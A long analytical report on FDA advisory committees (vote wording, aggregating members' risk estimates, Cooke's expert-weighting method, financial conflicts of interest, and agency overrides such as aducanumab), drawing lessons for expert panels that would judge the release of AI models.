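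The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023) records that all three questions concerned patients "who meet the criteria specified in the proposed indication". The proposed indication, which states whom the device is for, covered patients whose high blood pressure was uncontrolled despite medication and patients who tolerated medication poorly. The panel thought the trials had tested neither group. One member who voted no on effectiveness said he might change his vote if the wording were more specific, and another who voted yes on the balance of benefits and risks did so on condition that the wording changed. A better-worded question could easily have produced a different majority.

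The FDA approved the device in November 2023 but reworded the indication (FDA, 2023). The device was now an addition to other treatment, for patients whose blood pressure remained too high despite drugs and changes in lifestyle, and the indication no longer mentioned people who tolerate drugs poorly. The FDA also required Medtronic to follow the remaining trial patients for three years and enrol 1,300 people in a new study. The minutes show that the panel disagreed about how well the device worked and for whom, and that nobody voted that it was unsafe. An authority that had seen only the last vote would have had less to guide it towards conditions like the ones the FDA set.

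### Asking for a probability

Corriere could express his doubt only by abstaining. If an authority asks for a probability instead of a verdict, members can say how doubtful they are, and the authority can set the limit for approval. By the formula in the first section, approving only when the chance of severe harm is below 5 per cent means treating a wrongful approval as nineteen times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The authority, rather than the members, would make that value judgment.

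But somebody has to combine the members' estimates. Suppose five members put the chance of severe harm within a year of release at 1, 1, 2, 5 and 40 per cent, and the authority accepts anything up to 5 per cent.

| Method | Result | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Each member votes by the 5% limit | 4 to 1 in favour | yes |
| Median | 2% | yes |
| Pooled odds | 3.6% | yes |
| Mean | 9.8% | no |

The first two methods give the same result whether the most worried member's estimate is 6 per cent or 99 per cent. This protects the panel against a wild estimate, but it also means ignoring the one specialist who has seen something the others have missed.

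If the authority thinks that one of the five members is right but has no idea which, it should use the mean, which gives each estimate one fifth of the weight. The 40 per cent estimate then adds 8 percentage points to the mean, so that member can block the release even if the other four answer zero.

To pool the odds, the authority converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five results together and takes the fifth root. This gives odds of about 0.037, or a probability of 3.6 per cent. Compared with the mean, this method gives less weight to high estimates and much more to very low ones. If one of the members who said 1 per cent said one in a million instead, the pooled figure would fall to 0.6 per cent, while the mean would barely change. A member who said zero would bring the result to zero, whatever the others thought. This gives an overconfident optimist on a safety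 panel far too much power, unless the authority sets a minimum permitted answer.

Asking the member who said 40 per cent for her reasons is likely to be more useful to the authority than choosing between averages. She may know of an attack that her colleagues have not considered, or she may count as severe a harm that they regard as minor. If the members still disagree after that conversation, the mean is the safer default for a risk this serious, because it keeps four confident members from overriding one estimate that could be right.

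### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

The authority could also find out whose estimates deserve more weight. The earlier formula for vote weights needed a record of each member's past judgments. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that creates such a record by testing the experts first.

Each expert answers questions from her field whose answers the organisers know and she does not. For each question, she gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values if she judges her own uncertainty well.

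Her calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. With N questions, the organisers calculate

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p),

where s is the share of true values that fell into a range, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four ranges. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With twenty questions, an expert whose true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 into the four ranges scores 1. One whose results are 3, 7, 7 and 3 scores about 0.10. If they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half of the true values lie outside the limits she was 90 per cent sure of, she scores about 0.00014.

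The organisers multiply this score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so that she can't do well by giving very wide ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers set the cut-off where the combined panel scores best on the test questions, then take the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

In the example with five members, the weights could decide whether the system is released. If the member who said 40 per cent earned half the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the weighted mean would be 21 per cent. If she were excluded for falling below the cut-off and the others had equal weights, it would be 2.25 per cent.

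The case for testing experts is strong. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tests whether the weights still work on new questions, using 49 studies with 530 experts. It sets the weights from the experts' answers to 80 per cent of the test questions, scores the panel on the rest, and repeats this for different splits. The weighted panel had a higher combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

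The gain came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, the weighted panels did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54. A safety panel might prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it a little more often.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises another objection, that such comparisons judge Cooke's method by the same score it uses to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the panels' central estimates were from the truth, which the score does not reward. When they averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. Much of this improvement did not require testing the experts, because combining their full distributions with equal weights and then taking the middle value was already much better than averaging the middle values.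 An authority that doubts the performance weights can still ask members for ranges and combine those with equal weights.

The choice of test questions causes more trouble, because related questions can make good experts score badly. Calleo (2026) shows this in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. If all the questions concern one unusual year, a single surprise counts against an expert many times. In his simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 per cent. His main estimates imply that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Twenty questions about one AI model's test results could be related in the same way.

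The available test questions also differ from those an AI panel wants to answer. Organisers could ask members about unpublished evaluation results or counts of past incidents, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes with known frequencies, and someone who predicts evaluation results well may know little about how criminals would use the model. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that researchers can rarely check even ordinary studies against the quantities they set out to estimate. A release panel may therefore do better to use the test to show members how overconfident they are than to disregard the estimates of those who fail it.

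### Structured estimates of AI risk

Researchers have begun to collect AI risk estimates in this more disciplined way, mostly for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) covers one step, in which a criminal group tries to develop and deploy malware. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and asked how likely the group was to succeed with that model's help. By repeating this with harder tasks, they linked test scores to estimates of real harm. A panel could use this link to set its limit before seeing a particular model's results.

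The study used the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes. Experts first study the risk model alone, then give an estimate and written reasons for each quantity. The organisers collect these and direct the discussion to the largest disagreements. Everyone then estimates again, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Experts don't have to agree or change their minds. Making the first estimates independently guards against herding, and the discussion gives those who disagree a chance to explain why.

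In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds. For each quantity, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the limits. One model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide fifty sets of estimates with reasons, which is a lot of work. The experts were also a convenience sample, so their average does not represent the field.

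Breaking a risk into steps lets members see where they disagree, but small errors can build up. If a model multiplies ten factors and the panel overstates each by a fifth, the result is about six times the correct value. Members who are all pessimistic about AI, or all optimistic, would probably err in the same direction at every step.

Larger groups are possible when the task is simpler. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method to have 272 experts from different countries judge which AI risks deserve priority. In this method, experts answer in rounds and see anonymous feedback in between. A ranking of risks can help an authority choose a panel's questions, but it can't show whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

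*Scalable Delphi* (2026) goes further by replacing the experts with language models. This would make fifty estimates easy to obtain, but the paper cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's and skewed positive. Simulated members that all run on one model would probably also share its mistakes, so a hundred of them might be little more informative than one.

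## Financial conflicts of interest on FDA panels

Test questions like Cooke's can show how well an expert judges evidence, but not whether she would slant her answer to favor a company that pays her. A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that gives a panel member a stake in the outcome. Drug companies hire leading specialists to run trials and give advice, and the FDA wants many of the same people on its committees. The FDA therefore has to decide which ties to accept to get their expertise.

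### What members declare

Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about their own finances and those of their spouse and dependent children, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The form covers current investments, jobs, consulting work, contracts and grants linked to the topic, and paid speaking, writing and expert testimony from the past 12 months.

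FDA staff check panel members for financial conflicts, where the meeting could affect a member's own or her family's money, and for "appearance issues", where a relationship might make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality. A member with a financial conflict may not take part unless the FDA grants a waiver. The FDA can grant one if the interest is too small to be likely to affect her advice, or if the need for her expertise outweighs the conflict. In January 2025, a committee reviewed an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The FDA granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and considered the holding too small to matter.

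When the FDA grants a panel member a waiver for a financial interest, it normally has to publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. It publishes nothing similar when it lets a member take part despite the appearance of a conflict, which it did 123 times between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, urged the agency to disclose these cases too, because outsiders who discover such ties later often call them undisclosed conflicts.

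Waivers are now rare. For 107 drug committee meetings between June 2018 and September 2024, GAO counted 2,566 invitations, 123 recusals (cases where a member stayed out because of a possible conflict) and 51 waivers. The cancer committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers. Cancer specialists who have never worked with a company that makes cancer drugs are probably hard to find.

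The FDA's screening for conflicts depends on what panel members choose to disclose. FDA officials told the auditors that they do not check the disclosure forms against other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. One such source is Open Payments, a federal database of what drug and device companies pay doctors. After a committee reviewed a heart device made by Abbott, KFF Health News searched the database and found Abbott payments associated with 10 of the 14 voting members, including almost $200,000 for one member (Fortune, 2024). Some of these ties may have ended before the meeting, and the form asks mainly about current ones, so the records don't prove that anyone broke the rules.

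The rules also leave some participants out. The industry's representative on a committee, who has no vote, is exempt. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to members whose patient groups take money from drug companies. In 2025, the FDA also held five roundtables with outside scientists, which its officials say are not covered by the federal law on advisory committees.

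### The laws of 2007 and 2012

In the early 2000s, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Lurie and colleagues (2006) report in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* that it could allow smaller investments.

Congress tightened the rules in 2007, after the Vioxx scandal. The new law, as printed in the U.S. Code, barred members from any matter in which the committee's advice could affect their financial interests. The FDA could still grant a waiver if a member's expertise was essential, and could let her vote or only join the discussion. The law also capped waivers relative to how often the FDA had granted them in fiscal year 2007. The cap started at 95 per cent of that rate in 2008 and fell to 75 per cent in 2012. If one participant in five had needed a waiver in 2007, for example, the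 FDA could have granted them to 15 per cent of participants by 2012. It added a limit of its own in 2008, refusing waivers to anyone whose conflicting interests came to more than $50,000, as Golec and Vernon (2009) explain in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*

Congress repealed both the special ban and the cap, effective October 2012, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The general conflict law for federal employees still applies to committee members, so the FDA still needs waivers. But waivers did not become common again, and from 2015 to 2024 they never covered more than about 4 per cent of participants in a year.

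The 2012 law also required the FDA to publish guidance on how it reviews declared interests that do not disqualify a member. In 2019, the agency withdrew its old guidance, which set out a ten-step procedure for judging conflicts, because it planned an update. By March 2026 it had published no replacement, so outsiders could see who received a waiver but not how the FDA decided who needed one.

### Whether ties decided the votes

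Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a financial tie at 73 per cent of the meetings, and more than half of the regular committee members declared one at 22 per cent of them. The FDA recused regular members in only about 1 per cent of their appearances.

The researchers then recounted 76 votes on specific drugs without the members who had financial ties. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and was unchanged at 4. No members had ties at the remaining meetings. The majority did not change sides in any case.

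This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous and removing a few members cannot reverse a unanimous vote. It can reverse a close one. At the 2005 meeting on Vioxx and two similar painkillers, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports a similar pattern in the cancer committee's votes on six uses of three immunotherapies. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers backed the companies more than three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds for the others. Without the members who had waivers, one of the six results would have been different.

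A recount also assumes that each member affects only her own vote. Members of the committees that Lurie and colleagues studied still voted in turn, so a member with a financial tie could have swayed those who voted after her. The researchers looked for such an effect by comparing meetings with many conflicted members to meetings with few, and found no relationship between conflicts and the outcome.

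Members with a tie to any affected company were 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting. The effect came from members with ties to competitors, who were 20 per cent more likely to vote for it. Members with ties to the sponsor appeared less likely to do so, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that comparison and the estimate could easily be wrong.

Oddly, panel members who consulted for a drug maker's rival were more favourable to the drug than members with no ties. According to Golec and Vernon, whose study the FDA funded, the FDA objected that such a member is voting against her own financial interest, so her vote can't be evidence of a conflict. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. If they are right, excluding people with ties would change a panel's outlook even if no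 company had bought a vote.

Members of the public who spoke at the hearings had more financial ties than the people who voted. Of the 771 speakers in the study, at least 37 per cent had a financial tie, and on 47 occasions sponsors had flown speakers in. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but still does not require it. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher said that speakers with conflicts were more likely to recommend approval.

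### Ties to the sponsor alone

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. This let her separate members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

She reports odds ratios, the factor by which a tie multiplies the odds of a vote for the sponsor compared with having no ties. The table converts them into the chance that a member with a tie votes yes, if a member without ties would do so 50 or 80 per cent of the time. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals worked out from her published p-values, so they are approximate.

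| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Likely range | Yes votes, if 50% without ties | Yes votes, if 80% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.1 | 60% | 86% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 54% | 82% |
| Seat on the sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 83% | 95% |

A seat on the sponsor's advisory board is associated with much more support for the sponsor than an ordinary tie is, although the range is wide. Paid speaking for the sponsor and owning part of it were also associated with more votes in its favour, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

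Pham-Kanter concluded that members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable bias. One explanation is that they have less reason to favour any one company. But the confidence interval for that group includes 1.49, the estimate for members with ties to the sponsor alone, so the study might have missed a bias of the same size.

These are correlations, and a company probably invites doctors onto its advisory board partly because they already like its drug, so the opinion may come before the financial tie. This makes little difference to a regulator choosing a panel, because the member has the same leaning either way. It does matter for the remedy, because a member who already liked the drug would not change her mind if she had to give up the fee.

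Financial ties were also less common than in the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied. The average committee had a member with a conflict at half of its meetings. A few biased votes among a dozen rarely change a result, so a study can find strong bias in individual members but little effect on recommendations.

### Whether members with ties know more

Other researchers argue that financial ties mostly indicate expertise. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. When they used a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. A member's expertise predicted her vote better than her finances did.

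*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a version of the same study, reports that members also became more likely to vote for approval after the 2007 law, which is presumably the opposite of what Congress wanted. The sharp drop in expertise may have made members slower to spot the flaws in a company's case. But the law took effect only two months after the FDA introduced simultaneous voting, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

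In an earlier report, *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) judged members' votes by the FDA's final decisions. Members with conflicts were about 40 per cent less likely than others to disagree when the FDA approved a drug, which Golec and Cooper took as a sign of good judgment. This test is weak because a member who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval. The institute that published the report also has a Pfizer lawyer on its board.

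Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to separate skill from bias. In principle the two can be told apart, because bias makes a member more likely to vote yes on any drug, while skill makes her more likely to vote yes on good drugs and no on bad ones. Their statistical model estimates both for each member, using her publications, research grants and financial ties. Members with ties were more skilled and more inclined to vote yes. Removing the ties would have changed their votes only slightly. As with the models in earlier sections, the result depends on how well the model infers which drugs deserved approval.

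*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, reports mixed evidence on whether financial ties affect members' votes. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a financial tie. Studies that group advisory board seats, research grants and shares in a competitor together find little effect, while Pham-Kanter separated them and found a large effect in a small group of members.

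### Payments after the vote

Companies can also pay panel members after they vote. The journal Science checked payment records from 2013 to 2016 for 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. In those records, 41 of the doctors had received nothing from the drugs' makers or competing companies, and 40 had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support. BioSpace's *Investigation examines Big Pharma payments to FDA advisers* reports that no member of the panel on AstraZeneca's heart drug Brilinta had declared a conflict, but four later received money from the company.

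The FDA said that panel members must declare a prospective employer but not payments they merely expect, so the declaration form doesn't disclose those payments. A company doesn't need to promise anything, because a specialist who has watched her colleagues become consultants can guess what it might do for her.

The payments do not prove that companies were rewarding votes, because a company with a new heart drug would want to hire heart specialists anyway, and the FDA chooses its panel from the same small group. A better test would be whether members who voted for a drug later earned more from its maker than those who voted against it.

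The payments were traceable through Open Payments, which covers drug and device makers. To trace payments to an AI panel's members in the same way, an authority would have to require AI developers to report what they pay outside experts.

### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure is attractive because the panel loses no experts. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how disclosure affects advice. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, others if it was high. When advisers were rewarded for high estimates, the researchers told only some of the participants about this incentive.

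Advisers who gained from accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the incentive was secret and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Disclosure left them worse off, with an average estimate of about $18 instead of about $17.

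The same researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and gave two explanations. An adviser may feel free to exaggerate once people have had fair warning, or she may expect them to discount her advice and exaggerate to compensate.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no effect from disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and the advice improved. Doctors have a similar choice, since they can refuse a seat on a company's board, but the advisers in the jar experiment had to take the incentive they were given.

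FDA panels also differ from the jar experiment because the agency's reviewers have studied the evidence themselves and hear from a dozen advisers, so they are much better able to notice an exaggeration than someone who has only glimpsed a jar. A conflicted member's colleagues on the panel may be easier to mislead, particularly those who rely on a specialist for one part of the evidence.

How the panel learns of a financial tie also matters. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. At the FDA, an official already reads out the waivers, and members vote simultaneously, so their votes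 stay private until the result appears.

### What each remedy costs

The effect of excluding an expert depends on who takes her place. Suppose a panel of seven decides by simple majority, and six of its members are each right 70 per cent of the time, as in the earlier examples. The best candidate for the last seat has a tie to the developer; without it, she would be right 80 per cent of the time. The only available candidate without a tie is right 60 per cent of the time. The table assumes that a tie multiplies the odds of a yes vote by Pham-Kanter's ratios, whether or not the system is safe.

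| Last seat | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker candidate, no tie | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Stronger candidate, ordinary tie | 12.1% | 90.3% |
| Stronger candidate, on the developer's advisory board | 17.3% | 92.1% |
| Nobody votes from this seat | 7.0% | 74.4% |

If the stronger candidate has an ordinary tie, excluding her makes the panel worse at both approving safe systems and refusing unsafe ones. If she sits on the developer's advisory board, excluding her reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. When safe and unsafe systems are equally common, excluding her is worthwhile if a wrongful approval is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true for a dangerous AI model, so the advisory board member should not have the vote. The case for excluding everyone with any tie is much weaker.

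Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can leave a panel without expertise it needs. Lurie and colleagues describe a committee that considered the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. But they found that 7 of the 16 committees kept the rate of declared ties at or below 20 per cent, so the FDA could often find people without ties when it tried.

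Another option is to let the expert speak but not vote, as the 2007 law allowed. The panel keeps her knowledge, though she can still sway the others. If nobody replaces her, approval still needs four votes but from only six people, which is why the last row of the table shows so many refusals. It is better to give her vote to someone without a financial tie. The FDA can already get much the same result by inviting her as a guest speaker, because guest speakers need no waiver but must declare their interests at the meeting.

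The authority could keep the experts and their votes by balancing the ties. It could prefer people who have worked for several developers, or seat someone with a tie to the applicant alongside someone with a tie to its rival. Pham-Kanter's results give some support to the first approach. The second is riskier because the two ties may not offset each other. In the study by Lurie and colleagues, members with ties to competitors were more favourable to the drug. An AI developer's rival might also want a lenient decision, because the panel could review its own model next.

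A cooling-off period requires a gap between working for a company and judging its product. A gap before the meeting excludes the experts with the most recent knowledge. This is a serious loss in AI, where a specialist who has been away from the leading developers for two years may never have worked on models like the one under review. A gap after the meeting doesn't exclude these experts, and it is the only one of these remedies aimed at later payments. Some experts would refuse to serve if they had to give up consulting work for a year or two, but none of the FDA studies measured how many.

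Shares are easier to deal with, because a member can sell them before she joins without losing her expertise. This option would help an AI panel, since many people who have worked for a developer own part of it.

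## When the FDA decides against its panel

Even a panel with no financial ties only advises the FDA, which can decide against its advice. In the best-known case, the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, in June 2021. Seven months earlier, none of the panel's eleven voting members had agreed that Biogen's successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked.

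### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later, it announced that one of them, Study 302, had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms, compared with 1.74 on placebo (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024, *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*). The other trial, Study 301, found no benefit.

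On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee four questions about aducanumab, and members could answer yes, no or uncertain. The vote counts come from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020).

| Question, shortened | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302 alone give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
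| Does a smaller, earlier trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug acts on the disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Can Study 302 reasonably serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the first of its *Draft Questions* (2020), the FDA told members to judge Study 302 "without regard for Study 301", the trial that had failed. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reports that members accused the agency of bias in how it presented the analyses. Within the agency, the neurology division was broadly positive, but the statisticians had found flaws and inconsistencies in the results.

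The FDA then approved the drug by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets it license a drug for a serious disease on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the surrogate was the reduction in plaque. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the agency's drug centre, acknowledged that the committee had not discussed this option (Cavazzoni, in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*). A month later, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021), in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, wrote that the FDA had agreed with the committee that the trials did not convincingly show a benefit on their own.

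The agency accepted its panel's answer, but its approval of the drug depended on a different question, whether clearing plaque slows the disease. It had never asked the panel that question. The members might have had much to say about it, since the drug had also cleared plaque in the trial that failed.

Three panel members had resigned by September 2021, and some complained that the process "made a mockery" of the committee's role. An 18-month congressional investigation criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen. Several large hospital systems refused to offer the drug, which at first cost $56,000 a year, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved trials. Biogen dropped aducanumab in January 2024 but denied that safety or efficacy was the reason, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and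 Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*. The company said it had looked for partners or outside money and found neither. It dropped the drug before the FDA's required confirmatory trial could show whether it works.

### How often the FDA and its panels disagree

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The FDA went against the panel 22 per cent of the time, more often when the panel was divided. In three quarters of these cases, the agency was stricter than the panel.

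Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, counts 62 decisions over eight years in which the FDA was stricter than its panel and 21 in which it was looser. In 12 of the 21, the panel had wanted a new warning, a restriction or a withdrawal, and the FDA had not acted within a year. The other nine were the only cases in those eight years in which the agency approved a product or a new use that its panel had opposed.

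*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 panel meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 of the 298 comparable votes, or 88 per cent. By November 2022, the agency had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that panels supported (97 per cent) and had declined to approve 40 of the 60 that they opposed (67 per cent). When the two disagreed in this study, the agency was usually more lenient than the panel.

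Most of this contradiction about direction disappears when both studies use the same follow-up period. Zhang and colleagues looked only at FDA actions within a year of the vote. Daval and colleagues report their figures for new drugs with and without that limit.

| Counted | Panel in favour, FDA had not approved | Panel against, FDA had approved |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
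| In November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73 per cent, almost the same share as in the older study. Over a longer period, the FDA becomes the more lenient party in most disagreements, because a company that is refused approval can return with better evidence, while the FDA seldom withdraws an approval. Of the 48 new products that the FDA held back against the panel's advice in the older study, 29 later won approval.

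This also weakens an interpretation by Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports that she took the gap between 97 and 67 per cent as a sign that the FDA looks for reasons to approve drugs. But after one year the two figures were nearly equal, at 85 and 88 per cent. When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, it typically took nearly two years, long enough for new trial results to arrive. Some of those approvals overruled the panel, but others relied on evidence it had not seen.

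Length of follow-up does not explain why the older study found more disagreement overall. In the newer study, the rate of disagreement on new drugs was 14 per cent after a year and 12 per cent at the end of follow-up, both well below the older study's 22 per cent. The years covered probably matter more. Almost half of the stricter decisions that Zhang and colleagues counted were from 2008 and 2009, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, and the period Daval and colleagues studied starts in 2010. The older study also included some medical devices and found disagreement after 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, compared with 3 of 26 in the newer one. How much each of these differences contributes is unclear.

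### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

Neither study shows how often the panels were right. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement: the panel may persuade the agency, it may predict what the agency would have done anyway, or the agency may have set up the panel to favour the decision it wanted.

If a panel and an agency are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 68 per cent of cases and are right in 94 per cent of those. If the agency copies the panel, they always agree and are right 80 per cent of the time. An authority that wants a useful second opinion should therefore be a little worried by very high agreement. FDA panels are between these extremes, since members read the agency's own analysis before they vote.

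The agency also has some control over who votes. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. If the FDA had been choosing temporary members for their opinions, they should have agreed with its later decisions more often than permanent members did. The majority of temporary members agreed with the FDA at 77 meetings and the majority of permanent members at 71, a difference small enough to be chance. When the majority of temporary members disagreed with the FDA, they usually wanted the product on the market.

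The agency's view is also hard to define. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that FDA scientists still had concerns about RP1 when a panel backed it in July 2026. Studies like these use only the final decision, so they would count an approval after such a vote as agreement, even if the agency's reviewers had opposed it.

Patient outcomes would be a better test. The closest substitute so far is the record of withdrawals and new boxed warnings covered in the discussion of simultaneous voting.

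### Whether a panel meets at all

The FDA can avoid overriding a panel by not consulting one. The share of approved drugs that it had first sent to a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Daval's team counted 482 novel drugs approved over those twelve years. Panels had reviewed 114 of them and voted against ten.

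That leaves 368 drugs that no panel reviewed before approval. If panels had opposed these at the same rate, there would have been about 32 more negative votes, three times the number of recorded overrides. The true figure is probably lower, because the FDA tends to consult panels on difficult cases. But even at a third of that rate, these drugs would have received about as many negative votes as the FDA overrode.

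The FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised that use without calling the committee back.

The decline also has less troubling explanations. Meetings take a lot of work, the pandemic disrupted the agency, and the FDA may have become more selective. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies in a given case. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA either to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to summarise its reasons for not doing so, but the summary goes in a letter to the company. A 1979 regulation lists priorities for review, including drugs that are the subject of "major scientific or public controversy". Daval and Kesselheim (2023), in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, say that these priorities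 are effectively non-binding and that the FDA generally doesn't refer to them when it declines to hold a meeting.

### The FDA's committees in 2025 and 2026

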